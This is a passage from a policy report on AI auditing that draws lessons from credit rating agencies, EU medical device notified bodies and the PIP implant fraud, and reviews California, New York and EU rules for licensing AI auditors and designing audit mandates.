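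But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for differences between industries. The 7.7 and 2.2 are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that competition inflated company ratings. Competition can even improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered a market that had only one.

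Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the future profits an agency could protect by staying honest. With a rival in the market, an agency would lose less if someone caught it giving the equivalent of a false pass on an emissions test. An analyst who rates a bond too high may also have retired before anyone can tell, because an agency may first rate a bond 10 or even 20 years before the issuer finishes repaying it.

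### Shopping works even when every agency is honest

Issuers can also get inflated ratings from agencies that never lie. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives the top rating to 10% of risky bonds, and the agencies' mistakes are independent. If an issuer can secretly get ratings from two agencies and publish only the better one, a risky bond has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of getting the top rating. With three agencies, the chance is 27%. Investors therefore see ratings that are too favourable on average, because issuers don't publish the ones they reject.

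*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models three problems together: issuers shop for favorable ratings, agencies understate risk to win business, and investors take ratings at face value. In the model, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly with the same standards, because a second agency lets issuers shop for a better rating. Agencies are also more likely to understate risk in a boom. Bolton and colleagues suggest requiring issuers to pay before they learn the rating and agencies to publish it.

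Moody's and S&P already had a policy that made it difficult to shop for ratings on ordinary company bonds. They rated nearly all such bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, and published the result, so an issuer could refuse to pay for a bad rating but couldn't hide it. This worked because large companies publish detailed accounts. The issuer of a more complicated security could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. AI falls in between, since anyone can test a public chatbot without the developer's permission, but only the developer can let someone examine an unreleased model or the inside of a released one.

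### How weak loans became AAA bonds

The worst failures came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into layers called tranches. If some of the loans default, the bottom tranche takes the losses first, and the top tranche loses money only after the ones below it are gone. This lets a bank make an apparently safe investment out of risky loans.

For example, suppose a pool holds two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% if the defaults are unrelated, but 10% if the same event would make both borrowers default. The tranche's risk therefore depends on how likely the loans are to default together, which the agencies underestimated for home loans. They treated a pool of mortgages from many parts of the country as well diversified, but then house prices fell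 nearly everywhere. Securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 64% of the downgrades of complex securities in 2007 and 2008. By October 2008, losses on CDOs had cost Citigroup alone $34.1 billion.

This could have been an honest mistake. S&P's president told Congress that virtually nobody had anticipated the collapse. The SEC examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including one in which an analyst said a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". There were also programming errors, and S&P admitted to some in its ratings of another complex product.

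Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, separated mistakes in the model from decisions to overrule it. Using data on 916 CDOs from one of the three large agencies, they compared how much of each CDO could be rated AAA under the agency's own model with how much the agency actually rated AAA. If the model was the only problem, the two figures should have matched.

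The agency often gave CDOs a larger AAA share than its model supported. In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to a CDO's AAA share. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest increases. For the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8 points, while for the top fifth it added almost nothing. Experienced managers, insurance and other protections didn't explain the pattern, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades.

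The agency also did not meet its own published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its limit for AA, the next grade down. Taking both problems into account, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In the draft, they estimate that the 916 CDOs were overvalued by a total of $86 billion as a result.

Issuers had power in these negotiations. The banks that assembled CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew what rating the model would produce before they asked for one. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to leave and try another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions, and that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often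 than those rated by only one of them. The agencies seem to have been copying each other's leniency to avoid losing clients. If issuers had simply been picking the most generous agency, tranches with two matching ratings should have been safer.

Even so, model error probably did more damage than the adjustments. A bond that deserves a BBB rating rarely defaults within a few years, so if the model had been right about house prices, most of these tranches would have survived despite their inflated grades. But the adjustments removed a margin of safety that investors turned out to need.

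The same agencies did better with ordinary companies. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Company bonds carried the same regulatory licence as CDOs, and their issuers also paid for ratings, so neither the licence nor the payment can explain the CDO disaster alone. CDOs differed in that outsiders found them much harder to check, and a handful of banks brought the agencies a large share of their CDO business.

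### Congress removes the licence, or tries to

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways of judging risk, as White and Partnoy had recommended. The Senate also voted for Senator Al Franken's more radical plan, in which a public board would have chosen the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. The final act only ordered the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never adopted the plan, so there is no US evidence on whether assignment would have improved ratings as it improved Gujarat's audits.

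In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argues that the reforms failed and that regulators thwarted Congress at every step. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for well over 90% of outstanding ratings by the SEC's count, roughly the same share as before the act, although smaller agencies have gained share in complex securities. Congress also didn't change the references to ratings in private contracts and pension funds' own rules. Open Banker, a newsletter that favours more competition, points out that California's largest public pension fund accepts only the three big agencies for several of its investment programmes. The Federal Reserve initially did the same when it lent to companies during the pandemic.

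Mennillo and Sinclair's *A hard nut to crack* treats this continued reliance as a reason to doubt the regulatory licence argument. If the law had been the only source of the agencies' power, they should have lost much of it once the law changed. Investors may also want a common scale that everyone recognises, even if it isn't very accurate. But the law may have created the habit of using ratings, and a regulator who removes the legal benefit decades later can't expect the habit to disappear too.

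The quality of ratings since the reforms is mixed. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the act, agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information than before. The act had exposed agencies to more lawsuits and penalties, and they seem to have protected themselves by giving lower ratings rather than more accurate ones. For pools of company loans, which are closely related to CDOs, Griffin and Nickerson (2020) found that 8% of AAA tranches didn't meet S&P's own modelling criteria. Griffin owns firms that consult on such matters, but the study, like the earlier work, compared ratings with the agency's own standard.

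Insurance regulators went furthest in abandoning credit ratings. For mortgage-backed securities, they replaced ratings with a third party's estimates of expected losses (Hanley and Nikolova, 2020, *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*). The regulators chose the firm that made the estimates, so issuers could no longer shop for a more favourable one. Regulators can therefore use outside judgements without letting those being judged choose who makes them.

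### Which AI certificates come with legal benefits?

Several laws already give AI companies something for meeting a standard or doing tests, but few of the benefits work like a bond rating.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, offers a presumption of conformity. If a company builds a high-risk AI system according to official European standards, the authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. For most high-risk systems, the company may judge for itself whether it has followed the standards. For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, following the standards in full lets the company avoid an outside examination that it would otherwise need. Developers of general-purpose models can also rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

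These benefits give companies a reason to lobby for standards that are easy to meet, much as banks designed CDOs around the rating agencies' software. Companies have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, since many don't need an auditor.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, rewards companies for finding their own violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it, and a company has a defence if it discovered the violation itself through certain methods. These include adversarial testing and, if the company substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework, internal review. A certificate of compliance wouldn't be enough, because the company must have found the violation. Companies therefore have a reason to want testers who find faults, though a company that expects nobody else to notice a fault may still prefer not to look.

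The version of California's SB 813 introduced in 2025 was much closer to a regulatory licence. A state-approved private body could have certified a developer's model, and the certificate would have given the developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. If the enacted version gives certificates similar weight in court, California's verification organisations will be selling legal protection as well as information. Otherwise, developers will need another reason to pay these organisations.

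Government purchasing can have the same effect. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services, including AI services that run in the cloud, only if they are authorised under a security programme called FedRAMP. The seller normally pays an accredited assessor to test its security, so a favourable assessment can open a very large market. But officials at the agency that will use the service also review the evidence and accept the remaining risk, so they have a reason to care whether the assessment is right, unlike an investor who bought a rating only to satisfy a regulator.

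### A defence that rewards the wrong audit, and one that doesn't

The chatbot company from earlier in the report was $220,000 better off with a quick audit than with a thorough one. Suppose that a favourable audit also gives the company a legal defence. The company has a 2% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, and the defence would halve that chance, so a certificate is worth $5 million. The thorough auditor has a 10% chance of refusing to certify the model, and the quick auditor has a 1% chance. Choosing the thorough auditor therefore costs the company an average of 9% × $5 million = $450,000 in lost protection, which raises the advantage of the quick audit from $220,000 to $670,000. A more valuable defence would raise it further. The defence has made strict auditors more expensive to hire, although the legislature may have intended it to reward safety.

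The result reverses if the defence can fail. Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer can examine the audit and ask the court to disregard it, and the court agrees for 60% of quick audits but only 10% of thorough ones. The quick audit's protection is now worth about $2 million on average (0.99 × 0.4 × $5 million), and the thorough audit's is worth about $4 million (0.9 × 0.9 × $5 million). The company is nearly $1.9 million better off with the thorough audit, after counting its higher price and the losses it prevents.

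Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies sued over stolen data a defence of this second kind. The company must show in court that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, so paperwork that an expert witness could easily discredit gives it little protection. But a court looks at the audit only after someone has been harmed and has managed to sue. If victims can rarely trace a harm to an AI model, courts will examine few audits, and a company may reasonably expect its own to go unexamined.

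## Licensing the testers: medical device certification

A court can judge an auditor only after someone has been hurt, but a government can act earlier by deciding who may work as an auditor. The European Union has done this for medical devices since the 1990s. At first, the member states approved too many firms, some of them careless. They then made the requirements stricter, and manufacturers had to wait for the firms that were left.

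### How a device reaches the European market

A company that makes a higher-risk device, such as a heart valve, can't sell it in the EU until a notified body has certified it. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess products before they go on sale. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state and pays its fees. The notified body reads the technical file, inspects the factory and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Makers of the simplest devices, such as walking sticks, assess their own products.

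This certificate is worth more to a manufacturer than a credit rating is to its buyer, because the manufacturer can't sell the device without it. The state's main protection against lenient notified bodies is its power to withdraw their designation. But until 2013 each national authority assessed its own country's notified bodies alone, and a careless decision by one authority let devices onto the market in every country.

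### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved the design. The design file specified a gel made by Nusil, an American supplier.

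Most of this was a compliance audit of PIP's procedures. The notified body had to judge whether the quality system, if followed, would produce implants that met the legal requirements, and visit periodically to check whether PIP was following it. The law also allowed it to make surprise visits and to test implants, but didn't generally require either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never ordered an inspection of the implants.

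From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. Employees hid this gel when they knew auditors were coming, and PIP deleted the purchases from its computerised purchasing records. An auditor who followed the paperwork from the design file to the factory floor would have seen the approved gel at every step.

But PIP didn't falsify its records of its purchases from Nusil. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed six tonnes of gel. An auditor could have found the fraud by comparing PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants it made, or by asking Nusil how much gel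 it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland argued in court that this comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to account for PIP's purchases of other Nusil materials, its other kinds of implant and any gel it had in stock. It said auditors normally check samples of records and would make such a comparison only if something looked wrong. The company also said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. These arguments might excuse auditors who missed a fall in purchases, but they are less convincing for 2004, because the auditors told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a routine visit.

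France's health products agency finally found the gel when its own inspectors visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. The implants were by then rupturing at an abnormal rate, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reports, so the inspectors had reason to be suspicious. They also didn't depend on PIP for fees. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed, PIP went into liquidation, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud.

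TÜV Rheinland was a well-known company with qualified staff, and it would presumably have passed a much stricter licensing test. A licence can show that an auditor is competent, but someone still has to check whether it did the work. A check like the comparison of gel with implants would also work well for AI. A developer that claims to have run thousands of hours of safety tests must have used computing time, and an auditor could look for that time in the bills.

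### The courts disagree about who was responsible

Thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP had no money left. Courts had to decide whether a notified body has any legal duty to patients, who never hired it, and how suspicious it has to be of a client.

The German courts sided with TÜV Rheinland. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000, but an appeal court rejected her claim, reasoning that certification was meant to satisfy the rules on selling devices, not to protect patients. The court also considered announced visits sufficient when nothing suggested wrongdoing. But in 2013 a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

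In its 2017 judgment, the EU's court held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, they must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a device may not meet the rules. The court left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation.

French courts then spent years deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had already cleared the company in 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. The Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in 2018. In a separate group of cases in 2021, the Aix court found the company liable. It awarded 13,456 claimants provisional damages of €3,000 each, or about €40 million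 in all, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court rejected the claims of another 6,205 women who couldn't prove that they had the certified model.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. But it sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon, because the Aix judges had held the company responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, French courts confirmed in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have exposed the defect.

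TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud, though a victim of fraud can also be negligent. The old law also deserves some blame, because it made surprise visits optional in a market where manufacturers chose their inspectors. A notified body that made such visits would have had higher costs and more irritated clients than its competitors.

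### The hip that didn't exist

In 2012, reporters from the medical journal *The BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* tested how easily a manufacturer could find a lenient notified body. They posed as representatives of an invented Chinese company seeking approval for a metal-on-metal artificial hip. Their file described a design much like hips that manufacturers had already withdrawn for releasing metal into patients' bodies. The reporters found notified bodies prepared to approve it.

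The reporters were looking for lenient notified bodies, so their investigation can't tell us how common they were. But a manufacturer with a bad device needs only one. Suppose each notified body has a chance *p* of being lenient enough to pass the device, and the manufacturer can approach up to *n* of them. Its chance of finding a lenient one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In 2012 there were about 80 notified bodies for medical devices. If *p* is 5%, a manufacturer willing to try all of them has a 98% chance of success. Closing 30 at random would only reduce this to 92%. Lowering *p* to 1% among the remaining 50 would reduce it to about 40%. Few manufacturers would approach 50 firms, but a consultant who knows the market could direct them to a lenient one. A regulator therefore gains little by having fewer auditors unless it removes the lenient ones.

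Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), also in *The BMJ*, looked for harm from Europe's easier approvals. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they found 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls among those approved first in Europe (plausible range 1.4 to 6.2).

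The comparison makes Europe look worse because all 77 devices approved first in the United States had also been approved in Europe, while 103 of the 232 approved first in Europe hadn't received US approval. Manufacturers also chose where to apply first, and may have taken their riskier ideas to Europe. Even if European approval did let through more dangerous devices, notified bodies may not have been at fault. US law generally required makers of high-risk devices to show that they were effective, while European law required them to show only that the devices were safe and performed as intended, so even an honest notified body would have approved devices that the US regulator would have refused.

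### Stricter licences and a long queue

The European Commission first responded to the PIP scandal by tightening the existing system. In 2013 it recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and compare the quantity of important raw materials a factory bought with the number of products it made. Experts from the Commission and other member states also began to join national authorities in assessing notified bodies, so that a lenient authority no longer assessed them alone.

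A new regulation adopted in 2017 went much further, requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence. Every notified body had to apply for designation again under stricter criteria. Only about 20 had succeeded when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and there were about 50 by 2025.

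These firms had to reassess the devices already on the market as well as new ones. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. About 17,000 of the old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The firms had issued fewer than 120 new certificates a month on average since May 2021, and at that pace replacing the expiring ones would have taken about twelve years. The notified bodies were speeding up, but far too slowly to replace them in time.

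In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, a trade association, manufacturers said that certification was taking 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. About half planned to withdraw some products. Trade associations have an interest in making regulation look burdensome, but the Commission also feared shortages in hospitals. In March 2023 the EU let most devices with old certificates stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if their makers applied for new ones in time. Stricter licensing thus led the EU to extend certificates issued under the more lenient system, in some cases until eleven years after the new regulation passed.

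In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and notified bodies could visit factories less often. This would give inspectors more time to work through the queue, but it would also remove some of the repeated checking that the PIP scandal had led lawmakers to demand.

### What a shortage does to an auditor's honesty

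A shortage of auditors also has an advantage. By creating one, strict licensing can make auditors more honest even if it doesn't select more honest people. In the earlier formula, honesty pays if *q* × *D*, the expected cost of a false pass, is at least *s* × *V*, the expected cost of annoying the client. A notified body with a year's worth of applicants waiting can replace a lost client immediately, so *V* is only the profit it loses before the next client starts, which may be close to nothing. *D* is also larger, because its designation is worth more when few competitors have one.

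Licensing works only if the regulator is willing to withdraw a licence. Suppose one notified body has certified a fifth of the devices in Europe's hospitals. If it lost its licence, thousands of manufacturers would have to wait for other notified bodies to certify their devices, and some patients might go without treatment. The regulator might therefore only issue a warning, and a notified body that expects only a warning has much less to lose. A regulator that oversees 80 small notified bodies can close one with little disruption outside the industry.

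A shortage also probably leads overloaded notified bodies to prefer large manufacturers with experienced regulatory staff, because their files take less effort for the same fee. A small company with an unusual device may wait longest, even if its device would help patients more.

### American manufacturers mostly go straight to the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids much of this problem by deciding for itself whether a device can go on sale. Since the late 1990s, it has also accredited private firms to review applications for some low- and moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of these firms, which sends its recommendation to the FDA for a final decision. Few manufacturers use the programme, and private firms have handled only a small share of applications.

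The programme has given manufacturers little reason to hire private reviewers. A manufacturer that uses one avoids the FDA's fee but has to pay the reviewer, and for years FDA staff often repeated much of the reviewer's work. A European notified body can give a device access to the market, whereas an American reviewer can offer only the chance of a faster decision. Because the FDA has the final say, manufacturers also gain less from shopping for a lenient reviewer, since the FDA may reject a careless recommendation. The programme saves the government much less work than Europe's system does, because the FDA still needs enough experts to decide every case.

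### Which AI systems need a notified body?

The EU's AI Act reuses the system of notified bodies, but it lets developers assess their own systems for most of the uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. A hiring tool that needs an outside audit in New York City can therefore go on sale in the EU without one. The act also doesn't require a notified body to assess general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

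Two groups of AI systems do need outside assessment. The first is biometric systems whose developers haven't followed official European standards in full. Until those standards exist, developers have to hire a notified body, so delays in writing the standards create more work for notified bodies. When the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority does the notified body's job.

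The second group is AI in products that already need assessment by a notified body under other EU laws, which includes much medical software. The manufacturer can have the AI requirements checked in the same assessment. This saves it from hiring two firms, but adds work for notified bodies that already have long queues. Their experts on hip implants and heart valves may also know little about machine learning.

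The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, standards were late and member states had designated few notified bodies under the act, if any. EU lawmakers have since moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. With medical devices, the EU extended the deadlines only after the new system had started and the queue had grown too long. This time it postponed the rules before a queue could form, so people will wait longer for whatever protection they offer.

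### California's two lists of auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for designating "independent verification organisations", while AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join to do certain work.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose these organisations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. An organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to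 suspend or remove an organisation, considering factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

No company has to hire one of these organisations, and lawmakers removed the defence against lawsuits that was in the 2025 version. A court may now treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. The organisations therefore have a modest regulatory licence to sell, and a company has some reason to buy a thorough audit if its lawyers expect it to impress a jury.

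According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the act from 2026 had audits that covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law. The final act defines an audit more narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. However, the designation criteria mention expertise in assessing risk, so the agency could still favour firms that are good at finding dangers.

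Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to the information in its application. It doesn't have to report its findings, so the state won't learn from these reports whether it has ever given a client an unfavourable one, which would be one of the most useful things to know about an organisation.

Registration under AB 1405 is compulsory but requires less of applicants. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit the bill covers without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must submit their contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words and a written account of their procedures. They do not have to pass an examination or meet a minimum qualification. An evaluator who only searches models for dangerous behaviour, without assessing compliance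 with state law, would seem not to need to register.

The rules on conduct are stricter than the entry requirements. Auditors can't assess their own work or seek a job with a client during the audit, and the audit team as a whole must have the skills for the work. The report must explain the audit's limitations, including any missing evidence or access, which could make readers less likely to mistake it for a guarantee of safety. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final act lets them start looking as soon as their part in the audit ends.

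The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. But its investigations start with complaints, and a client that has bought a false pass won't complain. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to know about a false pass, and the act forbids the auditor to punish employees who report one. Accountants, however, can meet most of the conduct rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates them. Large accountancy firms will therefore find it easier to enter this market than new AI specialists.

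The cost of the scheme could have the same effect. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At the rough price used earlier, New York City's auditors earned an average of about $20,000 from their published reports over sixteen months. The final act limits fees to the reasonable cost of the scheme but sets no minimum, so the state could keep small auditors in the market by paying part of the cost.

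California has thus begun to license AI auditors before creating much demand for their work. The Business Software Alliance objected that national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reported. But Europe's experience suggests that licensing takes years, so a state that waits until audits are compulsory may have no one qualified to do them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill early in 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

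### New York's bill and the risk of an empty list

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire auditors but has no body to approve them. California will approve auditors, but hiring one will be voluntary. A New York bill would both require audits and have the auditors approved. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May by Senator Andrew Gounardes, would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks.

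The verifier would also have to identify parts of the framework that were too vague to check, which would partly address the problem of companies that promise very little. It would judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the evidence. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary.

Until the end of 2028, developers would be free to choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, they could choose only verifiers accredited by the state office that oversees New York's law on frontier models. The office would have to set its accreditation rules by 1 July 2028. Applicants would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and would have to show they could manage conflicts of interest. The office could revoke accreditation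 and bar a verifier's employees from joining a developer for a period after they leave.

| | Who approves the auditor? | What must it show? | Who can remove it? | Must anyone hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body for medical devices | National authority, with experts from other states and the Commission | Expertise, independence, sound procedures | National authority | Yes, makers of higher-risk devices |
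| California verification organisation (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods, independence | The same agency | No |
| California registered auditor (AB 1405) | Nobody, beyond registration | Basic details and written procedures | The same agency; the accountancy board investigates accountants | Not under this law |
| New York verifier (S. 10373, proposed) | State office for frontier AI | Compliance and technical expertise, control of conflicts | The same office | Yes, large frontier developers |

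The period of free choice would give new firms time to gain experience before they applied for accreditation. It would also let developers get used to particular verifiers. The office might then find it awkward to reject a firm that several large developers already used.

The office would have only six months between its deadline for the rules and the date from which only accredited verifiers could do the work. European authorities had four years between the adoption of the medical device regulation and its start date, and designated only about 20 notified bodies in that time. New York would need far fewer verifiers, but some of the best-qualified people will have worked for the developers they would be checking. If the office had accredited nobody by January 2029, developers would be legally required to hire a verifier even though none could lawfully do the work. The federal FRONTIER Act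 avoids this problem for its deeper assessments, because that duty would begin only once a licensed assessor had capacity to take on the developer. New York's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, which may give its sponsor a chance to add a similar clause.

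## Fixed tests, required results and company plans

Even an honest, licensed auditor can only check a company against the duty that the legislature wrote. A legislature can write that duty in three basic ways. A prescriptive mandate specifies the test or the steps that a company must take. A performance-based mandate specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based mandate requires the company to write its own plan for controlling a risk and to follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) links the three designs to stages of a company's work, since a government can intervene when the company plans, when it acts, or when the results appear.

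### One duty, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from helping anyone build a weapon that could kill many people. A prescriptive law might read: "Before releasing a model, the developer must ask it the 2,000 questions in the annex. It may not release the model if more than ten of the answers would help a weapon builder." The auditor sells a test run. She asks the questions, has specialists grade the answers and reports how many would help a weapon builder. The work might take 60 hours. A regulator who doubts the result can repeat the test on the same model.

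When a law fixes the test, an evaluator can sell the same test to every developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that a test which needs only a model's questions and answers doesn't have to change when developers change how they build their models. But a fixed test doesn't protect anyone from dangerous answers to questions it leaves out. New York City's hiring law fixes the test in this way by requiring auditors to calculate the impact ratio.

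A performance-based version might read: "The model must not give anyone substantial help in building such a weapon." The auditor now sells an opinion, and to form it she has to look for ways to get that help from the model, which could take weeks. A regulator who doubts her opinion has to repeat the search. This version fails if nobody can tell whether a model meets the standard until someone has built the weapon.

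A required result can be worded more loosely or more tightly. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) compares a rule that vegetation beside a railway must not become a fire hazard with a rule that it must stay at least three feet from the track. A tighter weapons duty could give five qualified testers a week each and forbid release if any of them gets a usable answer. An auditor could check this more easily, but it would be much more like a fixed test.

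In the management-based version, the developer must write a plan for finding and reducing the risk, follow it and keep records. The auditor is paid to check the records against the plan. The price depends on how much the developer promised. A plan with five promises might take only a few days to check. This version fails if the plan is too easy to follow. Illinois's act mostly takes this approach.

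Coglianese and Lazer suggest that fixed steps are likely to work in an industry whose companies operate in similar ways and change slowly, and that a required result is likely to work for a problem that the government can measure cheaply. They see company plans as making most sense when neither condition holds. That seems to describe the weapons risk from frontier AI, since developers' methods change within months and nobody can count the attacks that a model might assist.

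### Why listed checks crowd out searching

Under any of these designs, an auditor's client can see some of her work more easily than the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks well and others badly. Its best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

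In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her time between two tasks, and her effort costs her the same whichever she does. The employer can measure only the first task, so he pays her

*pay* = *salary* + *a* × *measured result of the first task*

If *a* is above zero, every hour that she moves from the second task to the first raises her pay without adding to her work, so she stops doing the second task. If *a* is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her time as the employer asks, provided she is willing to do that much work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding other tasks that take time away from it.

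An auditor's listed checks are the measured task, because the client can't get a certificate without them. Suppose those checks take 60 hours, and a worthwhile open-ended search for dangers takes another 40. At $300 an hour, an auditor who does both must charge $30,000, while one who does only the checks can charge $18,000 for the same certificate. A buyer who needs only the certificate will take the cheaper bid. After losing a few contracts, the first auditor will probably stop offering the search, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

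Some buyers do want to know about dangers, and might budget $30,000 for the full 100 hours. If the legislature then adds 20 hours of new checks, such a buyer can afford only 20 hours of searching, half as much as before. A longer checklist can therefore make an audit worse at finding dangers even when the buyer wants to find them, unless the new checks find more than the lost hours of searching would have.

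### Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

American rules limited how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car could emit, and the authorities measured emissions in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory equipment and kept emissions within the limit during the test. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that on the road, the engines switched to a setting that favoured power and fuel economy, and emitted more than 40 times the limit. The company did this for nearly seven years before it was caught.

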